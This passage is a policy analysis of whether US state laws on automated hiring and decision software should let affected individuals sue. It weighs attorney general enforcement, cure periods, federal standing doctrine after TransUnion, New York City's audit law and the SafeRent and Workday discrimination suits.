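# The case for letting individuals sue under AI laws: consumer, civil-rights and labor groups on private enforcement

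## What a private right to sue is, and who is asking for it

From January 1, 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require employers that use scoring software to help reject a job applicant to give the applicant an explanation within thirty days. If an employer fails to do so, only the state attorney general can sue, not the applicant. Most other US state laws on automated decisions contain a similar restriction.

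These laws cover automated decision systems, meaning software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides about people. They apply when such a system contributes to a consequential decision, one about access to a job, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or a similar good. Duties fall on the developer, the company that makes the system, and on the deployer, the company that uses it on people. The people themselves mostly get process rights: notice that software is in use, an explanation of a bad result, a chance to correct wrong data, and review by a human. These rights are separate from the right not to suffer discrimination, and a company can violate one without violating the other.

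Consumer, civil-rights, privacy and labor groups want the people affected to be able to sue under AI laws. They argue mainly that attorneys general have too few staff to enforce these laws alone, and that older civil-rights and privacy laws already let individuals go to court.

### What the term covers

A private right of action is a person's right, under a law, to sue someone who harmed them by violating it. What the person can win depends on the law. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs credit files, is a generous example. A consumer who proves a willful violation can recover either actual losses or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000, which require no proof of loss, plus punitive damages and attorney's fees. Making the violator pay the consumer's lawyer is called fee-shifting. Without it, few people would hire a lawyer over a claim worth a few hundred dollars.

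Under exclusive attorney general enforcement, by contrast, one public office decides whether anyone brings a case. The applicant can complain to that office but cannot make it act. Colorado adds a cure period, which is time for a company to fix a violation before the state can seek penalties. If the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, the office must send the company a notice and wait sixty days. It may skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires on January 1, 2030. In its *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) accepted a one-year cure period as a fair allowance for a new law. It objected to letting the attorney general keep offering cures after that, because companies might then put off compliance until someone caught them.

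The Colorado applicant can still sue under older law. Someone who believes the software screened out applicants by race or age can bring a claim under the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and the new statute confirms that the developer and the deployer may each be liable for their share of the fault. But the applicant has to prove discrimination. If an employer didn't discriminate but never sent the explanation, it has broken only the new law, and the applicant can't sue over that. Not being told can also hinder a discrimination claim, because an applicant who never learns that software played a part has little reason to suspect it of bias. EPIC told Connecticut legislators that the state's residents had no way to know whether companies were using AI in decisions about them.

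A private right of action also differs from an internal appeal. Colorado lets a rejected applicant ask the employer for "meaningful human review" by someone who is trained, has authority to overturn the decision, looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the software's output. But the employer picks the reviewer and owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores, so an applicant can fix a wrong employment date but not dispute the score the software derived from it. If the employer ignores the request, the applicant must again rely on the attorney general. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) described similar rights in Colorado's earlier AI law of 2024 as a form of "self-help".

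### Standing

Even where a law plainly allows private suits, a court may dismiss a case because the plaintiff lacks standing, the legal right to bring the claim. In federal court, the standing requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits judges to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies". A plaintiff must show that they have suffered or are about to suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it.

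A legislature can create a claim by statute, but federal judges decide for themselves whether the violation also counts as a concrete injury. Two cases under the Fair Credit Reporting Act settled this.

In *Spokeo v. Robins*, as the lawyers Millar and Marshall summarize it, Thomas Robins alleged that a "people search engine" had published inaccurate information about him. The trial court dismissed the case because Robins had not properly pleaded an injury. The appeals court revived it, reasoning, in the words of the opinion that Open Casebook reprints, that violation of a statutory right "is usually a sufficient injury in fact". In 2016 the Supreme Court sent the case back for a fuller analysis. According to Justia's *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the Court said that a "bare procedural violation" does not give a plaintiff standing, but that in some circumstances the violation of a procedural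 right is enough without any further alleged harm. The Court did not decide which applied to Robins. The appeals court found standing again in 2017, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case a second time.

The second case defined the rule more sharply. TransUnion, one of the three big credit reporting agencies, sold businesses an add-on that checked a customer's name against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw the alert and refused to sell to him, saying he was on a "terrorist list", so Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy without the alert, then a separate letter that mentioned the alert but left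 out the summary of legal rights that the statute requires.

Ramirez sued for himself and for everyone who had received a similar letter over about seven months, a class of 8,185 people. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, a total of more than $60 million, which the appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court split the class in a 5-4 decision. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 people to outside businesses, and those people could recover because being labeled a potential terrorist to a third party closely resembles defamation, a harm courts have long recognized. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but the parties agreed that TransUnion had sent none of their reports to potential creditors in the period at issue. The majority compared their situation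 to a defamatory letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer, and held that they had no standing. On the claims about the faulty mailings, only Ramirez had standing.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberals, thought this was historically wrong. In his account, American courts had always let people sue over violations of their own rights without proving a loss, and had required proof of damage only when someone sued over a duty owed to the whole community. The first Congress, for instance, let copyright holders collect statutory damages without showing that they had lost money. TransUnion owed its duties to each consumer individually, so on this view every class member could sue. EPIC's *Article III Standing* takes the same side and describes the two decisions as casting "significant doubt" on Congress's power to create rights that people can enforce in federal court.

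### Why a missing notice is a hard case

Suppose the Colorado applicant could sue, and did so in federal court over the employer's failure to explain the rejection. The applicant would need to show an injury caused by that failure. Losing a job opportunity is a concrete harm, but the failure to explain came after the rejection and did not cause it.

*TransUnion* helps the applicant a little. The class members in that case had received the required information in the wrong format, and the U.S. Supreme Court's majority pointed out that they did not claim to have gone without it. The applicant, by contrast, received nothing. But the majority also noted that the Court's older decisions in favor of people denied information concerned public-disclosure laws, which entitle everybody to certain records. And it faulted the class for identifying no "downstream consequences" of the defective mailings,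 such as being kept from correcting an error before a report went out.

The applicant's best argument would be that the software misread their work history, that an explanation would have revealed which data it used, and that they would then have asked for a correction and a second look and might have got the job. That would probably be enough for standing, but the applicant needs details that the missing explanation would have contained. A plaintiff can sometimes start with plausible allegations and collect evidence as the case goes on, since courts ask for more proof at each stage. A class action is harder because every member must have standing to recover damages, so thousands of people who never got a notice would have to show what they would have done with one. In *TransUnion*, there was no evidence that anyone except Ramirez had even opened the mailings.

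The Congressional Research Service warned in *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* (2021) that a violation of a consumer's right to see the personal information a company holds might not be enough by itself to give standing to sue, because that right looks much like the right to a complete credit file.

The obstacle is smaller for state AI laws because Article III binds only federal courts. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that someone who fails the Article III test may still be able to bring the claim in a state court. State judges apply their own standing rules, some close to the federal one and some more relaxed. Whoever invokes federal jurisdiction has to establish standing, so a company that moved a missing-notice case from state to federal court would have to argue that the applicant had suffered a concrete injury. *TransUnion* therefore mostly pushes state-law claims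 about purely procedural rights into state court, where the result depends on the state.

### How a bill grants or withholds the right

The plainest way to create a private right to sue is to grant it expressly in the statute. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for example, makes a company that willfully breaks its rules "liable to that consumer". An express grant can also be narrow. California's general privacy statute lets consumers sue only when someone has accessed or disclosed their information without authorization. This limit leaves out most of the statute's other rights but also avoids much of the standing problem.

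A bill can allow private suits without mentioning them. Every state has a consumer protection act that bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and according to EPIC, all fifty include a private right of action. If a new AI bill contains a routine-looking line declaring a violation to be an unfair or deceptive practice, consumers can ordinarily use the remedies in the older act.

It can also mislead, because a later clause may rule out private suits. Colorado's statute makes a violation a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection act, but the next paragraph makes any part of that act inapplicable if it conflicts with the attorney general's exclusive authority. Two other sections add that nothing in the law creates a new private right of action. Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, as it stood in early 2025, had the same structure, and EPIC objected that it "takes away from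 consumers the right to hold companies liable". EPIC mostly proposed deleting the clause that blocked private suits, so that the ordinary consumer remedies would apply.

The complaint is fair as a comparison with how states usually treat unfair practices, but "takes away" is a little strong. Before such a bill passes, no one has a right to the notice, so no one can sue for not getting it. Colorado's version also expressly preserves existing claims under consumer protection, discrimination and product liability law. The groups' request that new duties come with the usual right to sue is reasonable, but a legislature that refuses it leaves no one worse off than before.

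### The groups and their opponents

The privacy organizations have made the most detailed arguments. EPIC is a nonprofit research center founded in Washington in 1994. EFF, which works on civil liberties in digital technology, urged Colorado to amend its 2024 law to let ordinary people sue, which it called "the best way to ensure robust enforcement". Consumer Reports, best known for testing products, and the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, speak for consumers. The American Civil Liberties Union, which works through state affiliates, focuses on civil rights, but its Connecticut affiliate asked for private rights of action in Senate Bill 2 on behalf of "consumers and workers".

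Unions have joined the debate because these bills also affect workers. Colorado's definition of a consumer includes employees and job applicants, so a law placed among the consumer statutes also governs hiring and pay. The labor groups involved are the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose members include health care, building-service and public employees; the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which began in the telephone industry; and the state bodies of the AFL-CIO, the national federation of unions.

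These organizations often act together. Consumer Reports (2024) announced a joint letter to Colorado legislators whose signers included EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America, the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO, a Teamsters local and the state branch of the American Federation of Teachers. The letter asked that both consumers and local district attorneys be able to sue. Only the consumers' right to sue would be a private right of action. Letting district attorneys sue would spread public enforcement among more offices, so a legislature worried about an overstretched attorney general could grant that request and refuse the other.

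Business groups, notably the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, lead the opposition. The Chamber filed a brief in *Spokeo* and holds that a "mere technical statutory violation" should not be enough to sue in federal court. Its legal reform arm, the Institute for Legal Reform (2022), complains that some appeals courts have applied *TransUnion* too loosely.

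## The argument that attorneys general cannot enforce these laws alone

EPIC (2025) set out the groups' argument about staffing in its Connecticut testimony. Attorneys general are "often under-resourced" and cannot bring a case against every company that breaks the laws they enforce. Companies know this, and some will risk not complying. If consumers could sue as well, companies would have "strong financial incentives" to meet their duties. The state would also save money, because private plaintiffs would do some of the enforcing.

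Consumer Reports (2025) wrote to the same committee a day later with a milder version of the argument. It pointed out that Connecticut's attorney general already enforces many laws, and argued that leaving one more to that office alone creates "a risk of infrequent enforcement". EFF went further in its comments on Colorado's 2024 law, arguing that no agency will ever have the resources to pursue every violation and that industries often "capture" the agencies that are supposed to regulate them.

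Even if attorneys general are short of staff, private suits might not make companies behave any better, so the two claims need separate evidence.

### What Colorado budgeted for

Colorado's cost estimate for its new law provides a check on the staffing claim. On May 6, Colorado Legislative Council Staff estimated in the *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026) that the attorney general's department would need $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post in the 2026-27 budget year, and nothing the year after. The money pays for part of an assistant attorney general's time to consult interested parties and write rules, and none of it is for investigations. Once the rules are finished, the department will review complaints under the new law alongside its other deceptive trade practice complaints, and investigate what it can with existing staff.

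According to the Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026), the original estimate for the bill was $100,403 and 0.8 of a full-time position, and the figure fell by more than half after the Department of Law lowered its forecast of the work. This slightly weakens the groups' argument, since an office in desperate need of staff would not usually ask for less. But a department that wants a bill to pass also has a reason to keep the estimated cost low.

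In estimating the courts' workload, the fiscal note's analysts also assumed that developers and deployers "will abide by the law" and that few new cases would follow. Advocates might like to quote this assumption, since EPIC argues that many companies won't comply. But it isn't part of the estimate of the attorney general's workload, and it doesn't explain why the attorney general got no money for investigations.

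The Colorado Attorney General's office will have many organizations to watch. In *A view from DC*, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan (2026) of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explained that Colorado's law has no size threshold and covers nonprofits as well as businesses, while California's new rules on automated decisions apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue. A second new Colorado law, on chatbots, takes effect on the same day. According to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, chatbot operators will have to send the office annual reports, and the office has chosen to write rules for that law too, though the legislature did not require any.

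In October 2026 the attorney general's office published a revised draft of its rules. In the cover letter, which Crenshaw (2026) quoted in comments for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the office wrote that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies are still coming into compliance. An employer that carelessly fails to send one applicant an explanation is unlikely to meet that description. The Chamber, which wanted more protection for companies, objected that the statement does not bind the office or define those words, and asked for a grace period or a delay of at least twelve months.

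A court order can also stop an attorney general from enforcing a law, however many staff the office has. In April 2026 a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to start enforcing the state's 2024 law, or any law amending it, until the office had finished its rules and the court had ruled in a case brought by the AI company xAI. Such an order would not ordinarily bind private plaintiffs who had no part in the case, although the companies they sued could raise the same legal objections.

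Colorado's example mostly supports the claim that attorneys general have too few staff to enforce these laws alone. The state created new duties for a very large number of organizations but paid for no new investigators. Its existing consumer protection lawyers can take these cases only by putting off others.

### How employers responded in New York City

EPIC also claims that companies notice weak enforcement and act on it. The closest thing to a test is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain kinds of hiring software must commission a bias audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The law gives job applicants no right to sue. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it, mostly by responding to complaints, and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

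For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, looked for the required documents in October and November 2023. They spent up to thirty minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Consumer Reports, one of the organizations behind the study, wrote in *New Research* that the law was falling far short of its goals.

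The researchers said they could not tell whether the 95 percent of employers that had posted nothing were breaking the law. They called this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot know whether an employer has violated the law or was never covered by it. An employer might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also email its notices after people apply, which the students would have missed because they didn't submit applications. The sample also leaned toward professional jobs, since most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates.

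Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law does not apply to them. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

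EPIC at least partly accepts this explanation. In its Connecticut testimony, it cited the study as a reason to tighten the bill's definitions and blamed the low numbers partly on companies' freedom to exempt themselves. If vague definitions caused most of the problem, private suits would not fix it directly, because a plaintiff would have to prove how much weight the employer gave to a score. But Wright and colleagues noted that the New York law has no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. A private lawsuit would provide one, and a court could make the employer hand over its records.

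A clearer rule might help at lower cost. Colorado's October draft presumes that software influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. The Chamber wants that test removed because a decision would meet it even if the reviewer had reached the same result independently.

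A later audit by the State Comptroller, described in the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), called the New York City department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same documents.

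Those are failures of competence as much as of staffing. The department did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, and it has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It is a city agency, so its record may be weak evidence about a state attorney general. But the record suggests a better reason for private suits than the one EPIC gave. A public enforcer can have a budget and still do the job badly, and when it is the only enforcer, people have no other way to get the law enforced.

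### The odds a company faces

The numerical example below makes EPIC's reasoning about deterrence easier to check. Every figure in it is invented except Colorado's maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation.

Suppose that sending proper explanations would cost an employer $100,000 a year. The employer doesn't send them, and fifty rejected applicants get no explanation. If each missing explanation counts as one violation and the court imposes the maximum, the penalty is $1 million. The employer also has to spend the $100,000 it tried to save to fix the problem, plus $10,000 on lawyers, so getting caught costs $1.11 million in total.

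A calculating employer would multiply that sum by the chance that the attorney general brings a case. At a 2 percent chance, skipping the explanations has an expected cost of $22,200, far less than the $100,000 cost of complying. Complying becomes cheaper once the chance passes about 9 percent.

Now add Colorado's sixty-day cure period. The employer spends $110,000 to fix the problem in time, and there is no penalty.

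| Chance of a case in a year | Expected cost of skipping, no cure period | Expected cost of skipping, with cure period | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $22,200 | $2,200 | $100,000 |
| 10% | $111,000 | $11,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $555,000 | $55,000 | $100,000 |

With a cure period, complying is cheaper only if the chance of a case is above about 91 percent, and no realistic budget would let an attorney general bring cases that often. In this example, abolishing the cure period would encourage compliance far more than doubling the office's staff. A new right to sue would add little incentive to comply if the same cure period applied to private plaintiffs.

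The real statute is stricter than this, because an employer that has worked out the odds is violating the law knowingly and can lose the chance to cure. But the attorney general's office has to show that the violation was knowing, which takes investigators. If the employer thinks the office has a one-in-five chance of showing this, the break-even point falls from 91 percent to about 32 percent, which is still high. The attorney general can also seek a court order against future violations, even after a cure.

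A reasonable argument for cure periods is that a company can correct an honest mistake under a new law and give applicants their explanations within sixty days, which a fine paid to the state would not do. Consumer Reports nevertheless asked Connecticut to remove its cure provision, arguing that attorneys general can already drop cases that no longer seem worth pursuing, so they don't need a law that makes them wait.

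Unlike the employer in the example, some real employers obey a law because it is the law or because they fear bad publicity. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some New York employers had moved away from hiring software altogether after Local Law 144 took effect, even without enforcement. EPIC's claim probably holds for some companies, but nobody has measured how many.

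### Are attorneys general catching up?

Attorneys general have become much more active on AI since the Connecticut testimony in early 2025. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general sued the company on October 14. Tech Policy Press reported that month in "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

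A month later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit for AI cases. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will lead enforcement of a state law that requires developers of certain advanced models to publish their safety practices and report serious problems, and will help enforce laws on chatbots and on intimate images. James (2026) wrote in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* that it will also share its expertise with the rest of the office. Neither account includes the unit's staff size or budget.

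This is real growth, but little of it would help a rejected job applicant. New York's announced priorities are privacy, scams, cybersecurity and online safety. The OpenAI suits concern one very large company and a hugely popular product. An attorney general who can bring only a few cases has good reason to choose ones like these over a case about fifty missing letters from a single employer.

Opponents of private suits see that choice as an advantage. A public enforcer can weigh how much harm a violation did, go easy on a small nonprofit that misread the rules, and focus on cases where a win helps the most people. A private plaintiff has no duty to consider any of that. The groups can answer that, with a private right to sue, the attorney general would keep this discretion and still choose the big cases, while an applicant whose case the office passed over could bring it alone. That is a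 good answer for the applicant, but a private plaintiff could still sue the small nonprofit that the attorney general might have spared.

EFF responds that public enforcers can also use their discretion badly, if the industry they regulate captures them. A little evidence supports this worry. A group of attorneys general set up an AI task force in November 2025 with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners, and the announcements included statements from both companies, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. But eleven months later eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, which captured regulators would not usually do. In Colorado, business and consumer groups have both criticized the attorney general's draft rules. The Chamber thinks they go beyond the statute, while EPIC said in October 2026 that they contain provisions companies could use to evade responsibility.

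A legislature that accepts the staffing claim could also hire more lawyers. Colorado's $46,190 used about a thousandth of the $42.3 million that the Joint Budget Committee had set aside for bills outside the main budget. Ten times as much would have paid for about four full-time posts. Even this could not cover every violation, as EFF would reply, but a law can deter people without punishing every one. In the invented example without a cure period, a one-in-ten chance of punishment was enough to deter.

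EPIC's more practical reply is that private suits would spare the state the expense. The state would not pay the plaintiffs' lawyers, but it would still pay for judges and courtrooms. The Colorado analysts expected little extra work for the courts, partly because they assumed that companies would obey the law. Their estimate was for a bill that only the attorney general could enforce, so a version with private suits would have needed a new one, and filing fees might have covered only part of the cost.

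### Whether private suits would change behavior

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that private suits would make companies comply. EPIC and Consumer Reports cite no study for it. EFF argues that people in Illinois and Texas have similar rights over their biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, but that people in Illinois enjoy those rights far more because they can sue. EFF gives no figures. Supporting the claim would require evidence that companies in Illinois follow the rules more often than similar companies in Texas, and that this is because of the right to sue rather than the size of the damages or some other feature of the laws.

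An applicant who receives no notice, like the students in New York, cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or used no software. An attorney general can investigate before filing a case, but a private plaintiff usually has to file first and demand documents later. Private suits would therefore probably work best when a company sends a defective notice or an employee reveals what the company has been doing.

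The size of the damages also matters. If all fifty applicants in the invented example sued and won $500 each, the total would be $25,000, and even an employer certain to lose would save money by not complying. Only larger damages or fee-shifting would give it a financial reason to comply, so a bill that grants a right to sue without either might achieve very little.

Lawsuits can also discourage openness. An employer that publishes a bias audit may give evidence to applicants who want to sue for discrimination under older laws. Wright and colleagues suspected that this was happening in New York. Of 386 ratios comparing how different groups fared in the published audits, only nine fell below 0.8, the usual warning line for discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and several had clients who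 paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The city's penalty for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. These employers seem to have weighed the risks much as EPIC would predict, but private litigation was one of the risks that led them to withhold the audits. A right to sue over a missing audit would encourage publication, and there is no evidence on which effect would be larger.

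Comparing two states with the same notice duty, only one of which let applicants sue, would provide better evidence. Researchers would also need to know which employers use the software, or they would run into the same problem as in New York. Colorado will provide some evidence from January 2028, when its attorney general must start reporting each year on enforcement actions under the law. Those reports will count the cases the office brought, but the legislature will still have to guess how many violations occurred.

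## The argument from civil-rights and privacy law

The groups also have an argument from fairness, which holds even if private suits deter no one. An applicant can sue if a manager rejects them because of race. If a legislature bans the same discrimination by software but lets only the attorney general enforce the ban, the applicant has fewer rights merely because a company used software. Consumer Reports told Connecticut legislators that Senate Bill 2 differed in this way from the state's civil-rights and consumer protection laws, which let residents seek redress themselves.

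The bill's ban on discrimination was also weaker than those in older civil-rights laws, which forbid discrimination outright. The bill required companies to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination, and presumed they had done so if they met its mostly procedural requirements. EPIC objected that this standard "treats algorithmic discrimination as less harmful than discrimination by any other means".

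The fairness argument works well against a bill like that. It is harder to apply to Colorado's 2026 statute, which mostly requires notices, explanations, corrections and reviews, because employment discrimination law has no general duty to explain a rejection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does require lenders to give their reasons when they turn down an applicant, and an applicant who doesn't get them can sue. EPIC and Consumer Reports did not mention that act in Connecticut, though it is a closer match for a missing explanation than the laws they relied on.

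### Do all fifty states let consumers sue?

EPIC's claim that consumer protection laws in all fifty states allow private suits comes from Justia's survey *Consumer Protection Laws*. The claim is correct, but the right to sue is much weaker in some states than in others. Under California's unfair competition law, people who have lost money or property can ask a court to stop the conduct but can't get damages. Another California statute does allow damages for some deceptive practices. Colorado doesn't allow class actions for statutory remedies.

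The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Protection in the States* (2018) found significant gaps or weaknesses in almost every state's law. It noted that Alabama's law exempts banks, other lenders, insurers and utilities, and requires consumers to give notice before suing. Carolyn Carter, who wrote an earlier edition, said when it was published that the laws of some states "provide almost no protection to consumers" (National Consumer Law Center, 2009). The center favors stronger laws and so has a reason to stress the gaps, but readers can check the exemptions in the statutes.

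EPIC's plan to rely on ordinary consumer remedies would not cover a bank or insurer that scores people with software in a state with Alabama's exemptions. In a state that requires a loss of money or property, it would also exclude most people whose only complaint is that they received no notice.

### How civil-rights law combines agencies and private suits

Before suing under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, a rejected applicant must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), usually within 180 days, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC tells the employer about the charge, may investigate, and can try to arrange a settlement or sue a private employer itself. Otherwise it sends the applicant a notice of the right to sue, and the applicant has 90 days to file suit. The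 EEOC can't block a weak case, because it issues the notice even when it finds no reasonable cause to believe the charge.

The Fair Housing Act does not require people to file an agency complaint before suing. A rejected tenant can complain to the Department of Housing and Urban Development within a year, sue within two years, or do both. The Justice Department can also sue a landlord over a pattern of discrimination.

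Private plaintiffs bring nearly all federal civil-rights lawsuits about employment and housing. In the year to September 30, 2025, the US government was the plaintiff in 93 of 14,540 new employment cases (0.6 percent) and 29 of 1,124 new housing and accommodations cases (2.6 percent), according to US Courts figures. Both categories include cases under laws other than Title VII and the Fair Housing Act, so the shares for those two laws may differ.

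Lawsuits are only part of enforcement, however. The EEOC received 91,503 new charges in fiscal 2025 and secured $660 million for workers, $528 million of it before litigation, according to HRMorning's *New EEOC Report*. The agency filed 94 suits on the merits (SGR Law, 2026), or about one for every thousand charges. Employers know that a worker can sue if settlement talks fail, which probably helps the agency, though these figures can't show how much.

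Civil-rights law therefore supports the groups' request for private suits alongside public enforcement, but not a right to skip the public enforcer in every case. Under an AI law modeled on Title VII, the Colorado applicant would have to go to the attorney general before going to court.

### SafeRent and Workday

Two private lawsuits show how far the older laws reach. Both rely on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

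SafeRent sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. In May 2022 two renters, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, and a community agency sued the company in Massachusetts, alleging that its scores were disproportionately low for Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. According to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the score counted credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, but ignored the voucher, which on average pays more than 73 percent of the rent. In October 2021 the median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers.

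SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. According to Fortune (2024), the Justice Department sided with the renters on that point, arguing that the software still played a role in access to housing. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the Fair Housing Act claims go ahead because the renters had adequately alleged that property owners relied solely on the score. Kelley dismissed the claims under Massachusetts's consumer protection statute, so the renters had to rely on civil-rights law rather than consumer protection law, which EPIC had emphasized.

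The case ended in November 2024 with a $2.275 million settlement. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, and the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) keeps the case under court supervision for five years. During that time SafeRent won't give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If it develops a new score, an outside party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it. The suit changed what SafeRent sells, though no court decided whether the old score was discriminatory.

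Derek Mobley's case against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, has gone more slowly. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, sued in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint. In July 2024 she dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims in the second version but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. Mobley had little direct evidence that software was responsible, and Lin relied partly on the number of rejections and on emails that arrived outside business hours, within an hour of an application.

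In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants about the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have since joined. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. The judge rejected that argument in March 2026, as Bussing explained in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

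The plaintiffs have had setbacks too. In January the judge said their lawyers appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel", and in June ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The plaintiffs have now asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported that Workday opposed the request in November and asked the judge to break up the existing age group. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. After nearly four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

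### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC had earlier supported Mobley in the Workday suit, citing its own guidance on hiring software, and later deleted that guidance. Trump had also fired two EEOC commissioners, which left the agency without a quorum. DeGroff, Scroggins and colleagues (2025) counted 93 EEOC lawsuits for that fiscal year and called the total a ten-year low. SGR Law counted 94.

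Trump's order bound the agencies but not the courts or private plaintiffs. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president can't repeal it by order. Less than a month after Trump signed the order, Judge Lin let Mobley contact other applicants.

The order gives the groups an argument that doesn't depend on staffing. If an agency's leaders stop enforcing a rule because they dislike it, private plaintiffs can still enforce it. A new state attorney general might likewise have little interest in an AI law that nobody else can enforce. But private plaintiffs also do worse without public help. The renters in the SafeRent case had the Justice Department's support, which new plaintiffs with a similar claim can't expect.

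### Are the older laws enough?

Opponents can point to the same two cases. In *R Street Testimony in Opposition to CT SB 2* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, told Connecticut legislators that discrimination by software is "already flatly illegal" under state and federal law. He urged them to enforce those laws and fill any gaps later. Goldberg and Hansen's *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, published in October 2025 by the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, cites Mobley's suit as an example of people using existing law.

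Consumer Reports answered that without a notice or an explanation, people can't easily find the facts they need for a discrimination case. The two lawsuits support this. Mary Louis knew about the screening because her rejection email attributed the decision to a "third-party service". Mobley had to infer that he had been screened, partly from the times of his rejection emails.

Workday's latest arguments also support it. Workday, the defendant, says there is "no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed features as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. The judge hasn't ruled on these arguments, but if they are right, applicants couldn't tell whether software had assessed them without a notice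 at the time.

A notice wouldn't have solved every problem, because someone who knows that software produced a score still has to show how it treated other people. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert didn't analyze age.

The groups' answer also falls short because it shows that applicants need notices, but not that they need to be able to sue when an employer fails to send one. If the attorney general made employers send notices, applicants could use them in the discrimination suits they can already bring. The case for a new right to sue therefore depends on the attorney general being unable or unwilling to enforce the notice rules.

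### What happened in Illinois

Privacy law offers a precedent for suing over a missing notice. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to give written notice and get consent before they collect biometric data. A person can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus attorney's fees.

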